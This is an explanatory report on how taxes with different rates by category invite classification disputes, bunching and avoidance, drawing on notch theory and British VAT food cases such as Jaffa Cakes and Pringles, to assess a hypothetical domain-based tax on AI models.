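# Classification disputes and gaming under category-differentiated taxes, and what they mean for taxing AI risk by domain

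## Taxes that differ by category, and the idea of taxing AI risk by domain

A category-differentiated tax is a tax whose rate depends on a product's legal category. Most countries have many. Britain charges no value added tax on most food but taxes sweets at the full rate, and a customs tariff can have thousands of entries, each with its own rate. When neighbouring categories have different rates, a seller gains by getting a product into the lower-taxed one. Sellers argue about what the category means, adjust a quantity that the law measures, design products to fit the lower-taxed definition, or declare a different identity or use for the product.

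A government would face the same behaviour if it taxed artificial intelligence (AI) models more heavily in subject areas it thought dangerous, such as biology. No such tax was known as of early December 2026, so any account of how AI developers would respond is inferred from older taxes.

### Excises, VAT, tariffs and corrective taxes

An excise is a tax on one good or activity, such as petrol, spirits or gambling. The government charges it per unit (per litre, for example) or as a share of value. Value added tax (VAT) covers nearly everything that businesses sell, and each business in the supply chain sends in part of the tax. Suppose the rate is 20%. A mill sells flour to a baker for £1 and adds 20p of VAT, which it sends to the tax office. The baker sells the cake for £3 and adds 60p, subtracts the 20p already paid on the flour, and sends in the remaining 40p. If cakes have a zero rate,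 the baker adds nothing to the price and still claims back the 20p, so the cake carries no VAT. An exemption is less generous because the baker adds no VAT to the price but cannot claim back the 20p.

A tariff is a tax on goods entering a country. VAT and tariffs are not excises, but officials who administer any of the three have to decide which category a thing belongs to, and sellers have the same reasons to contest the decision.

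A corrective tax makes a seller or buyer pay for harm done to others. Economists also call it Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. If a factory's smoke does £5 of damage to neighbours for each tonne of output, a tax of £5 a tonne leads the owner to stop producing any tonne that earns less than £5 of profit.

Almost no corrective tax measures harm directly. The damage from a bottle of spirits depends on who drinks it, how fast, and whether they drive home afterwards, none of which is known when the bottle leaves the distillery. Legislatures therefore base the tax on traits that an inspector can check before the sale, such as alcohol content, sugar per 100 millilitres, or the weight of a cigar. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes in its survey of possible AI taxes that a poor proxy taxes some harm too lightly and some harmless activity too much.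 Other tax categories have nothing to do with harm. For example, food often gets a low rate because poor households spend a larger share of their income on it.

When a law taxes a trait as a proxy for harm, a seller can cut the tax bill by changing the trait, which sometimes reduces the harm too. Reformulation changes a product's composition so that it crosses the line, meaning the legal boundary between two rate categories. Relabelling changes the product's name, description, accounting or declared use but leaves the product essentially the same. A legislature that taxes sugar to reduce its use may welcome reformulation, but relabelling loses revenue without reducing sugar.

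### Disputes, avoidance and misdeclaration

Some classification disputes are honest. Suppose a tax is £10 on every firework and £1 on every sparkler, and a company makes a sparkler that ends with a small bang. The company and the tax office agree on all the physical facts but disagree about whether the word "sparkler" covers the product. A tribunal can settle that disagreement.

A competitor removes the bang from its fireworks, which is lawful avoidance by reformulation. Another sells rockets in two boxes, tube and charge, for the customer to clip together, because the law defines a firework as a finished article. This is also lawful if the courts accept it, although the rockets go just as high. A smuggler who prints "sparklers" on a crate of finished rockets has made a false statement of fact. This is misdeclaration, which brings penalties and sometimes prison.

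The boundaries between these categories are blurred. If the company with the two boxes falsely tells the tax office that tubes and charges go to different customers, it has moved from avoidance to misdeclaration without changing the product. The distinction matters for how a government responds. More inspectors will catch the smuggler but won't stop the company from using two boxes, which requires a better definition.

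### Why a tax on computing power is not enough

A developer trains an AI model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on a smaller dataset to specialise the model or change its behaviour. The training mix is the proportion of each kind of data used in training. A domain is the subject area of a model's data or use, such as biology, chemistry or general text.

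Compute is the natural thing to tax because it can be measured, developers already pay for it, and the most capable general models use the most. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* describes a "FLOP tax" that the model's provider would pay, and notes that the EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold as a stand-in for capability.

Compute is a poor measure of danger for some specialised models. A model trained only on genetic or protein sequences may need a small fraction of the compute used for a general chatbot, but people who worry about biological weapons think it could still help somebody design a pathogen. Under a hypothetical tax of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax on a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be $100 million. The tax on a specialised model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be $100,000, which would deter nobody. Raising the rate until the tax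 on the specialised model reached $10 million would raise the tax on the general model to $10 billion.

Officials have shared the worry. In October 2023, the US government set a compute threshold for reporting biological-sequence models that was a thousand times lower than the general one. The lower threshold is evidence of their concern, but it does not measure how dangerous the small models are.

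The obvious fix is a domain-based AI risk tax, with a higher rate for domains thought more dangerous. It can tax the small model enough to matter without imposing an enormous charge on the large one. But somebody then has to decide which domain a model belongs to, which a tax on compute alone doesn't require.

### The economic argument for different rates

The most careful case for varying the rate comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they switch too early. The tax that corrects sector *i* is

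τᵢ = μ λ ηᵢ (δᵢ − γᵢ) Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and ηᵢ is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The term in brackets is the damage to society, per unit of the new technology's quality Q, minus the part that firms bear. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over all later years. Only ηᵢ and the term in brackets differ between sectors.

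The paper does not calculate tax rates from this formula, but its illustrative values can be used to do so. They include a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and social damage between one and five times a sector's output. Firms bear the square root of that multiple. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, the starting tax is zero in the least harmful sector and about 99% of output in the most harmful. With growth of 3.8%, the starting tax in the most harmful sector rises to roughly seven times output. These are not recommended rates, since the inputs are largely assumptions, but they show how far apart the right rates could be and how much they move when one assumption changes.

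Taxing every sector at a single rate would delay adoption without changing its order. Firms with the least to lose privately would still adopt first, and their sectors may be the ones that can do society the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They prove that, when sectors differ only in their damages, a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if sectors with higher private damage also have higher social damage. Where this isn't the case, they suggest banning the new technology in the most harmful sectors until it has proved fairly safe, which also requires sorting sectors into categories.

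Acemoglu and Lensman concede that sector-specific taxes require detailed information about damages and may be hard to implement. They think it is reasonable to assume the government has some of this knowledge, since the proposed EU AI Act already set different rules for systems whose intended use was "high risk". Their model doesn't address the further problem of firms misrepresenting their sector, because it assumes that the government knows each firm's sector and that no firm can pass itself off as belonging to another. Their sectors are also industries that use AI, whereas a tax on models would have to identify the domain from the training data or the developer's stated purpose, both of which are easier to change than a firm's industry.

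### Proposals that come near

Two informal proposals from people concerned with AI safety would partly price risk by type. The first is a data tax meant to slow progress towards general AI. It multiplies a model's parameters by the bytes of training data and by a factor for the type of data, then subtracts an allowance that spares small projects. A developer who trains an existing model further pays on the increase. The worked example sets the allowance at zero and uses a factor that puts the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text at $1 billion. With the same factor, the tax on a skin-cancer classifier with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents.

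The tax is designed to spare narrow models, including those in genomics, but someone worried about engineered pathogens would want genomics models taxed more heavily. At the same factor, a hypothetical genome model with 7 billion parameters and one terabyte of data would owe about $890,000, less than a thousandth of what the large model would owe. A legislature could use the factor for data type to reverse this ranking, but it would then in effect be taxing by domain.

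A more basic objection is that AI risk may be unsuited to pricing at all. A carbon tax works for emissions because each tonne does about the same damage, whoever emits it. But the first developer to reach a dangerous AI capability may add a great deal of risk and the tenth very little. If only a handful of firms are in the running, a government could also simply require a permit. I don't think this objection rules out a tax on specialised models, which more firms can afford to build, but it does weaken the analogy with pollution.

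The other proposal, "risk tokens", would charge users more for risky requests. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and providers commonly bill by the token. Software would classify each request and answer. A general question about protein folding would be billed at the normal price, while the price of questions about making toxins would rise steeply. Getting round a model's safeguards can take 50 to 500 attempts, which costs a few dollars at ordinary prices but would cost hundreds or thousands under escalating ones. A more ambitious version would classify the model's internal activity instead of its text. The surcharge is a company's price and not a tax, but it still depends on classifying each request. It would also shut out poorly funded researchers unless they received allowances.

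Legislators have gone elsewhere. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, and no heading among the 34 is a tax by risk domain. The nearest are taxes on robotaxis and on surveillance. The main bills in the US Congress draw their lines by size, revenue or effects on jobs:

- U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 6 August, would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. The rates start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
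- U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes itself as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". In practice it is a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies that reach $200 million in annual AI sales, as AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) explains.

The House bill does make one distinction based on use. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company deploying the model pays if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to the summary in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Such a company would have an incentive to claim a different purpose.

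Realtid's *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor?* reports that a British think tank, the Centre for British Progress, has proposed charging self-driving vehicles about 88 pence a mile to match the congestion they would cause. This would be a corrective tax on one use of AI, though the harm it addresses is traffic. Even these simpler taxes raise problems of definition. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

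### An illustrative schedule

No real domain-based tax on AI exists, so this report uses an invented one. Under it, a developer pays 30% of training cost for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data and 1% for any other model. The rates are illustrative rather than estimates, and are set far apart to make the incentive to seek the lower rate easy to see.

A developer that spent $10 million training a model owes $3 million at the high rate and $100,000 at the low one. The low-rate label therefore saves it $2.9 million, or $29 million if the model cost ten times as much. Under a flat rate, however high, the label would save nothing. For the $10 million model, an argument for the low-rate category with a one in ten chance of succeeding has an expected value of $290,000, before legal fees and any penalty, so even weak arguments are worth trying. Most of that money depends on the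 meaning of "primarily", which the schedule does not define, and on what counts as biological sequence data.

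## Why a jump in the tax rate changes what gets made

In 2010, the owner of a flat in one zone of Jerusalem paid a yearly property tax of 40.68 shekels per square metre if the flat measured up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 if it was larger. The higher rate applied to the whole flat, so going just past 120 square metres added about 1,682 shekels to the bill. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) relays an anecdote that some people bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. Economists call a jump like this a notch. The illustrative schedule also has a notch, at the line where its rate changes from 1% to 30%.

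### Products as bundles of characteristics

*A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) models how a notch changes the range of products on sale. It treats each product as a bundle of characteristics, an idea from the economists Gorman and Lancaster. A car, for example, offers some amount of power and comfort. Older tax theory starts from a fixed list of goods, so a new good requires a new calculation. In this model, a new good is only a new combination of characteristics that buyers already value. Tax law works in much the same way, since a statute that defines a car by its characteristics can cover cars that nobody has designed yet.

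Each buyer in the model chooses one product and keeps the rest of her income for something the government cannot tax, usually leisure. Buyers differ in how much they want power relative to comfort. Competing firms will make any combination that somebody wants, at a cost of z = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂, where c₁ is the amount of comfort, c₂ is the amount of power, and q₁ and q₂ are what a unit of each costs. The government draws a line at one level of power, written c̄, and sets two rates, with τ₂ higher than τ₁. The buyer pays:

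- (1 + τ₁)z if c₂ ≤ c̄
- (1 + τ₂)z if c₂ > c̄

As in Jerusalem, the higher rate falls on the whole cost and not just on the part above the line.

When the tax rate jumps at the line instead of staying at τ₁ for everyone, buyers who wanted no more power than the line allows make the same choice. Buyers who wanted slightly more switch to a car exactly at the line, because a tiny change from their favourite level of power hardly matters to them but saves them the whole jump in tax. The further a buyer's favourite level lies above the line, the more she gives up by switching, until one buyer finds the two options equally good. Buyers keener on power than that pay the higher rate, but they also spend less on the car than they would have at τ₁ and may choose a different mix of characteristics.

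The high-rate car that the undecided buyer would choose has much more power than the line allows. Nobody wants a car with power between the line and that level, so firms stop making such cars. Gillitzer and colleagues call this tax-driven product destruction. It happens wherever the government draws the line, unless there was no demand in that range to begin with.

Tax-driven product innovation also requires a new type of product. The model defines a type by its ratio of characteristics, so two one-pound packs of flour are the same good as one two-pound pack. The notch creates a new type if buyers crowding at the line want a ratio that nobody made before, such as a great deal of comfort with very little power. The model covers only combinations that firms already know how to make, not inventions that make new combinations possible.

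### Three-wheelers, panel trucks and arrows

Harberger (1995), in *Tax Lore for Budding Reformers*, recalls that Chile once had very heavy tariffs on cars and much lower ones on panel trucks, which have solid sides and no rear windows. Imports of panel trucks soared, and a new Chilean industry converted them by replacing the panels with glass and fitting upholstered seats in the back. Harberger also describes Indonesia, where the tax on motorcycles was far below the tax on cars. People there stretched three-wheeled motorcycles at the back and added a bench down each side to make eight-passenger motorcycles. In the terms of the model, these vehicles combined a lot of seating with little stability.

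Gillitzer and colleagues add a smaller case from the United States, where an excise applied to arrow shafts 18 inches or longer and manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long. The shorter arrow is hardly a new product, unlike a motorcycle that seats eight. Neither paper gives figures for any of the three cases, so the cases are good evidence that such products appear, but they don't show how much revenue is lost.

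### A worked example

Suppose the tax rate depends on a single trait. Every product costs £100 before tax and has a best level of the trait, which its maker would choose if the tax were the same at every level. Choosing a level d below the best costs 0.6d² pounds, in extra production cost or lost appeal to buyers. The tax is 5% up to level 10 and 20% above it, so going above level 10 adds £15 in tax.

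A maker whose best level is 11 can reduce it to the threshold of 10 for 60p. Reducing it from 14 costs £9.60, which is still worth paying to save £15 in tax. The maker breaks even where 0.6d² = 15, or d = 5. Makers therefore reduce every product between 10 and 15 to 10, and leave those above 15 unchanged and pay £20 of tax on each. If the higher rate were 10%, the jump in tax would be £5 and the break-even distance √(5/0.6), or about 2.9, so makers would reduce only products between 10 and about 12.9.

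Now suppose there are 200 products, spread evenly from level 0 to level 20, and that no buyer gives up the product altogether.

| | Rates of 5% and 10% | Rates of 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the line | £5 | £15 |
| Products that move to level 10 | about 29 | 50 |
| Cost of altering them | £48 | £250 |
| Tax collected | £1,356 | £1,750 |
| Tax if no product moved | £1,500 | £2,500 |

Tripling the jump from £5 to £15 makes the cost of altering products more than five times as large, because more makers alter their products and the additional ones make larger changes. The £5 jump raises £356 more than a flat 5% tax and wastes about 14p per extra pound raised. Increasing the jump to £15 raises another £394 and wastes about 51p per extra pound.

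The cost of changing the trait matters as much as the tax rates. If changing it cost a hundredth as much, the £15 jump would affect products up to ten times as far away, and those with a best level as high as 60 would move to 10.

### When a jump is worth having

A government that could set a separate rate for every combination of characteristics would never choose a notch, as Gillitzer and colleagues prove. In the example, replace the £15 jump with a ramp on which the tax rises by £3 a level, from £5 at level 10 to £20 at level 15. Makers with a best level between 12.5 and 16.25 now cut the trait by 2.5 levels and pay an intermediate amount, where before they either dropped to 10 or paid the full £20. No maker is worse off, revenue rises from £1,750 to about £1,773, and the cost of altering products falls from £250 to about £172. (The published proof uses a ramp steep enough to leave choices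 outside the gap unchanged. With the costs assumed here, nobody would leave level 10 under a ramp that steep, so the gain depends on the gentler slope.)

Real governments cannot administer a rate for every product. If a government can set only two rates and the line between them is already fixed, it should nearly always make the rates at least slightly different. Suppose buyers on each side of the line spend £1,000, and those above it are less willing to change what they buy. Raising the rate on products above the line by one percentage point costs their buyers £10 and might bring in £9, because they cut back a little. Lowering the rate on products below the line by one point gives their buyers £10 and might cost the government only £8, because they buy more. Buyers as a group are no worse off, and the government has gained £1. Bunching reduces this gain only slightly while the gap between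 the rates is small. In the worked example, a jump a hundredth of the size wastes only a thousandth as much. If the government doesn't mind who bears the tax, the rates should be equal only if buyers on both sides happen to respond equally.

How far apart the rates should be depends on leisure, which the government would like to tax but can't. Taxing skis more than work uniforms, to use the paper's example, is a roundabout way of doing it. For a given line, and again ignoring who bears the tax, the best rates satisfy

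[τ₁ / (1 + τ₁)] ÷ [τ₂ / (1 + τ₂)] = Γ × (E₂ / E₁)

where E₁ and E₂ measure how readily buyers below and above the line would give up the taxed good for leisure. Γ stands for the effect of bunching: it equals 1 if nobody bunches and is larger if some do. Take a higher rate of 20%, and suppose E₂ is half of E₁. Without bunching the lower rate should be about 9%. If bunching raises Γ to 1.5, an invented figure, the lower rate should be about 14%. Bunching is thus an argument for a smaller gap.

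Harberger thinks the leisure argument would put the highest taxes on cheap goods that people buy more of when their income falls, which nobody wants. If people had to work an hour or two less for less pay, they would feel poorer and probably take fewer holidays. By that test, the cheap goods are the ones that go with leisure. This seems to me a strong objection to the reason for having two rates, but it doesn't affect the results on bunching, which follow from the gap between the rates whatever its purpose.

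### Where the line should go

If the government in the worked example moves its line from 10 to 11, makers who had reduced their products to 10 can restore one level of the trait, which is a gain. But makers with a best level between 15 and 16, who had been paying £20, now drop to 11 and pay £5. The line is in the right place when the gain from moving it slightly equals the revenue lost, after allowing for the small amount of extra tax on the improved products at the line. The right place therefore depends on products some distance above the line, whose makers are close to indifferent about moving down to it.

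A good line therefore has few products for some distance above it. If nobody wanted to make anything between levels 10 and 15, the £15 jump wouldn't change any products or cause any waste. An empty stretch twice as wide would allow a jump four times as large without changing any products. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation* (2009), Kleven and Slemrod's earlier version of the theory, concluded that lines should avoid tax-driven innovation altogether. In the 2017 model, some is acceptable if the gap in rates is useful enough.

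Lawyers had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (1999) argues that classifying something is a way of setting its tax rate, so the classification should depend on what people would switch to, and the dictionary meaning of the category is a poor guide. If butter is taxed, taxing margarine as well keeps people from avoiding the tax by switching. A government should therefore generally tax a thing the same way as its closest substitute and draw lines between things that are poor substitutes. Harberger makes the same point about cars when he says that a tax on four-door sedans alone would be "utterly stupid", because buyers would switch to two-door ones.

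Weisbach adds, however, that if people would readily abandon something once it is taxed, a high rate on it does damage even when its closest substitute is taxed at the same rate.

Weisbach's main example is an old American test that decided whether a business paid corporate tax. The test looked for four features, such as centralised management, which owners could change with little effect on how the business ran. The Treasury replaced it with a line based mainly on whether the shares traded publicly. Weisbach imagines ten similar businesses, each of which would owe $100 as a corporation. The public-trading line taxes five of them and collects $500. Adding the older test would extend the tax to the other five, but four of them restructure to avoid it, so it collects only $100 more instead of $500.

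A line can also be too hard to avoid. If one business spends $99 getting round the strict line, and four would spend $20 each getting round the loose one, the loose line wastes $19 less. With the same revenue figures, it also collects more. The total waste depends on how much each business spends on avoidance as well as how many avoid the tax.

### Applying the model to harm

Gillitzer and colleagues built their model to study how to raise revenue efficiently, but they think its lessons also apply to corrective taxes. If the government can measure the harm each product does, it should tax that harm directly and add a uniform tax for whatever other revenue it needs. If it can only sort products into two groups, it has to divide them by a characteristic correlated with the harm. Their example is a "gas guzzler" tax on cars with engines above a certain size. The government should weigh the same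 considerations as before when choosing the cutoff, and some buyers will give up the car they wanted for one just under it, as they do under the American tax on cars with poor fuel economy.

The worked example shows that a notch can be a poor fit for a harm that rises smoothly. Suppose each level of the trait does £1.50 of damage to other people. The £15 jump leads 50 makers to remove 125 levels in total, which avoids £187.50 of damage at a cost of £250, so society would have been better off without the jump. If each level did £3 of damage, the same changes would avoid £375 of damage and be worth making.

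In both cases the effort is poorly distributed among makers. Those below level 10 and above level 15 do nothing, while a maker at 14.9 spends almost £15 to get down to level 10. A plain charge of £1.50 a level would lead nearly every maker to cut the trait by 1.25 levels. Each would spend about 94p and prevent about £1.88 of damage.

### Litigation, false declaration and enforcement

In the model, everyone can see how much of each characteristic a product has, and everyone pays what the law requires. Slemrod (2008) complains in *Toward a Theory of Optimal Tax Systems* that most modern tax theory similarly assumes the government can work out and collect what people owe at no cost.

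Suppose now that a maker in the worked example can falsely declare level 10 and expects to lose £4 in penalties on average, however large the lie. Makers up to about level 12.6 still alter their products, because that costs less than £4. Everyone above that level lies, including the makers above 15 who used to pay the higher rate, so the higher rate collects nothing. Harberger calls evasion "just another substitute commodity" and sees no real economic difference between converting a motorcycle and smuggling whiskey, since both use up resources to escape a tax. His remedy for evasion is penalties heavy enough to make honesty cheaper. Such penalties would have done nothing about the Chilean trucks, which really were panel trucks when they passed through customs. The model cannot fully describe those trucks, because its products keep the characteristics on which they were taxed.

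In the model, enforcement only explains why there are two rates and not thousands. Gillitzer and colleagues don't include the cost of inspectors or measurement, so a government can't use the model to decide whether a third rate would be worth adding. The model also leaves out the inspectors' own interests. Harberger doubts that any temptation to corruption is surer than a customs officer's power to choose between categories with very different rates. An officer can threaten an importer with the wrong category and take a "tip" for applying the right one, and an auditor would notice no loss to the treasury.

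The model has no courts because its line is a number that nobody disputes. Many real lines depend on several traits that are hard to measure. American law, for instance, uses twenty factors to distinguish employees from independent contractors. Slemrod points out that a notch confines disputes to cases near the line but raises the stakes in those cases. He compares this to grading, where every student has a reason to complain about a score out of 100, but only those near a boundary have a reason to complain about a letter grade, and they complain harder.

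## Disputes over the category of a food in British VAT

Many category boundaries in British VAT depend on ordinary words such as "cake" and "biscuit". A tribunal cannot measure whether a product is a cake, but its decision can move the product between a zero rate and the standard rate of 20%. Sellers and the tax authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), have argued over such words for decades.

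### How the law sorts food

The Value Added Tax Act 1994 gives food a zero rate, takes some foods out, and then puts some of those back. For sweet foods there are four steps:

1. Food for people has a zero rate.
2. Confectionery is an exception and carries the standard rate.
3. Cakes and biscuits return to the zero rate.
4. Biscuits wholly or partly covered in chocolate, or in something similar, go back to the standard rate.

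Chocolate therefore makes no difference to the tax on a cake but adds 20% to the price of a biscuit.

A note in the Act extends "confectionery" to "any item of sweetened prepared food which is normally eaten with the fingers". Most cakes fit that description, but the third step excludes them from the category. Under a separate exception for savoury snacks, the standard rate applies to potato crisps, sticks and puffs, and to similar products "made from the potato" or from its flour or starch.

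Lord Justice Newey (2025), in *The Commissioners for HMRC v Innovative Bites Limited*, traces the confectionery exception to a 1963 tax on luxuries, whose terms Parliament copied into the first VAT law in 1972. European rules let Britain keep its existing reliefs but not increase them.

The resulting lines follow no clear policy on health or need. In *Procter & Gamble UK v Revenue & Customs* (2008), Mr Justice Warren pointed out that turnip crisps are zero-rated but potato crisps are not, and could find no policy against junk food, savoury snacks or potatoes. Tax Adviser's *The Marshmallow Identity* (2026) gives the example of Nesquik, a milk flavouring that carries VAT in strawberry but not in chocolate. Judges often settle doubtful cases by looking to a law's purpose, but in food cases they have mostly had to rely on its wording.

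### Cake or biscuit

A Jaffa Cake is a small disc of sponge topped with orange jam and a layer of chocolate. Because of the chocolate, it is zero-rated if it is a cake but standard-rated if it is a biscuit. Customs and Excise, HMRC's predecessor, treated it as a cake from the start of VAT, despite misgivings, but later decided it was a biscuit. United Biscuits, which made Jaffa Cakes under the McVitie's brand, appealed to a tribunal, which decided the case in 1991. HMRC's *VFOOD6260*, a page of its internal manual, lists the factors the tribunal considered.

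| Factor | What the tribunal found | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A minor consideration | Little weight either way |
| Ingredients | Egg, flour and sugar in a thin batter, as for sponge cake | Cake |
| Texture | Like sponge cake, where a biscuit would be crisp and snap | Cake |
| Going stale | Turns hard, as cake does, where a biscuit turns soft | Cake |
| Amount of sponge | A substantial part of the bulk and texture | Cake |
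| Size | More like a biscuit | Biscuit |
| Packaging | More like biscuit packets | Biscuit |
| Place in shops | Generally with the biscuits | Biscuit |
| Way of eating | A snack for the fingers, where cake may need a fork | Not cake |

Apart from the name, four factors favour classifying Jaffa Cakes as cakes and four weigh against it, so the tribunal cannot have decided by counting. It concluded that Jaffa Cakes had enough characteristics of cakes to be accepted as cakes. Lawyers call this a multi-factor test, in which the tribunal weighs a list of features, none of them decisive, and does not have to state the weights.

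The four features that favoured classing the Jaffa Cake as a cake are properties of the food itself, while those against are its size and how people sell and eat it. The magazine Taxation reports that the evidence included an extra-large Jaffa Cake. This would have helped the company answer the point about size.

The tribunal had good reason to give the name little weight. Renaming a product costs almost nothing, so if the name decided the category, makers of chocolate biscuits could avoid VAT by calling the biscuits cakes.

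Some products have no such mixture of features. In an earlier case about Chocolate Dundees, a shortcake with a chocolate base, the tribunal saw no reason to class them as cakes and ruled that they were biscuits. In other cases the two sides agree on which factors to weigh and dispute only the result. vLex's *TC03754* summarises one such case, a 2014 dispute over snowballs, which are marshmallows covered in coconut. Both sides accepted that snowballs were confectionery and not biscuits, and disagreed only on whether they were cakes. Taxation's *Is it a cake?* (2014) reported that the two manufacturers wanted £2.8 million of VAT back. The tribunal found in their favour.

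### How much potato is enough

A laboratory can measure how much potato a product contains, but Parliament did not specify what percentage counts as "made from the potato". Procter & Gamble makes Pringles from a dough of potato flour, corn flour, wheat starch and rice flour. The tribunal that first heard the Pringles case put the potato content at around 42%, the other flours at around 15% and the fat at around 33%. An ordinary crisp is about 60% potato.

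Procter & Gamble argued that a product "made from" potato had to be all or nearly all potato. It also argued that Pringles were not similar to crisps, because they had a regular shape not found in nature, melted in the mouth and came in a tube. The company pointed out that customs tariffs put Pringles under a different heading from crisps, but the tribunal disregarded this because tariffs use a different test. The barrister Laura John (2009) wrote in *Revenue and Customs Comrs v Procter & Gamble* that about £100 million of past tax and £20 million a year depended on the outcome. The tribunal decided for HMRC in 2007, Warren decided for the company in 2008, and the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's decision in 2009.

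The Court of Appeal rejected the "nearly all potato" reading because crisps themselves would fail it. It also refused to set a minimum potato content. A court can tell that a product has enough potato without knowing the minimum, and Lord Justice Toulson thought that naming a figure would amount to legislating. Lord Justice Jacob called the matter "a short practical question calling for a short practical answer". Lord Justice Mummery thought a child who eats crisps would probably answer it more sensibly than a food scientist. Toby O'Reilly, a tax director at the accountants Ernst & Young, put the question to a five-year-old son, who thought that anything crunchy in a bag was a potato crisp.

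*Walkers Snack Foods Limited v HMRC* (Upper Tribunal, 2025) concerned the same wording, applied to Sensations Poppadoms, a small fried snack. The recipe was about 18% potato granules, 18% potato starch and 4% modified potato starch, with about 22% oil and 14% each of gram flour and rice flour. Walkers argued that the granules, which are cooked and dried potato, were not "the potato", and that only the 18% of potato starch should count. The Upper Tribunal counted all three ingredients, which made 39–40%, and held that the lower tribunal was entitled to find this sufficient. It also rejected the argument that gram flour was the essential ingredient of a poppadom.

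The name "poppadom" did not help Walkers either. The lower tribunal gave it no weight, reasoning that manufacturers can call their products what they like, and cited Hula Hoops and Monster Munch as examples. The Upper Tribunal thought the comparison was wrong, since those are brand names and "poppadom" is the customary name of a food. But the question was whether the product was similar to a crisp, and a food properly called a poppadom can still be similar to one.

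| Product | Potato content | "Made from the potato"? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Pringles | about 42% | Yes (2009) |
| Sensations Poppadoms | 39–40% | Yes (2025) |
| Pringles Dippers | 38% | No (2003) |
| Discos and New Recipe Frisps | about 27% | No (2011) |

These rulings do not set a threshold between 38% and 39%. The tribunal in the Dippers case thought a product had to be wholly or substantially potato, a test that the Court of Appeal overruled in 2009. The tribunal also had two other reasons for allowing the zero rate. It found that Dippers, which were scoop-shaped crisps for use with a dip, were neither similar to ordinary crisps nor ready to eat without further preparation. HMRC's *VFOOD8060* explains that the authority disagreed but did not appeal, because it would have had to win on all three points. Makers still don't know how little potato a product must contain to be sure of the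 zero rate, and the word "primarily" in the illustrative schedule would leave AI developers similarly unsure about training data.

The safest way for a snack maker to get a zero rate is to use no potato. By the time of the Pringles case, Skips, a rival snack that once contained potato, contained none and was zero-rated. The tribunal did not say why the recipe had changed. Such a change would have raised costs for Walkers, which used potato partly because gram flour was more expensive.

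Weisbach's argument that tax categories should follow what buyers would switch to counts against this whole exception. The Pringles tribunal listed the ten other snacks Pringles buyers were most likely to buy. Six contained no potato, and five of those six, including Doritos, were zero-rated. The tribunal spoke of the "unreality" of focusing on potato content, which had made sense in the 1960s, when crisps were the main savoury snack. Walkers' owner, PepsiCo, had surveyed customers on what they would buy if Sensations Poppadoms were unavailable. Walkers said most would choose other poppadoms, but the tribunals found the survey of little use because the Act requires a comparison with crisps.

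### A rule meant to end the argument

A legislature can shorten such arguments with a deeming rule, which puts anything that meets a stated test into a category, even if the category's name would not ordinarily cover it. In 1988, for example, the government added the clause on sweetened food that people eat with their fingers. Its main immediate purpose was to tax all cereal bars. The courts did not settle how strong the clause was until a case about marshmallows reached the Court of Appeal in 2025.

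The wholesaler Innovative Bites sells Mega Marshmallows, which are about five centimetres tall, compared with two for an ordinary marshmallow. In August 2019 HMRC assessed the company for £472,928 of VAT on four years of sales. The company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears the evidence in tax disputes. In 2022 the tribunal found that Mega Marshmallows were not confectionery in the ordinary sense. People bought them mainly to roast, the packets promoted roasting, and supermarkets put them with "world foods" or, in summer, with barbecue goods. The tribunal gave no particular weight to whether people ate them with their fingers.

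HMRC appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which reviews such decisions for errors of law, and lost again in 2024. The tribunal thought the clause created something like a presumption, so that a sweet food eaten with the fingers would usually be confectionery, but other features could outweigh this.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in March 2025. Newey held that the clause is conclusive, because the Act requires readers to interpret its food categories in accordance with the notes. Treating the clause as only a presumption would also have defeated the 1988 change, since a maker of cereal bars could still have argued that its product was not really confectionery. The court allowed an exception only for absurd results or foods that Parliament obviously did not have in mind. Its example was a sweet chilli chicken skewer, which is sweetened and which people might eat with their fingers. Newey thought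 it did not matter whether the clause was called a "deeming provision", but the ruling makes it a deeming rule in the sense used here.

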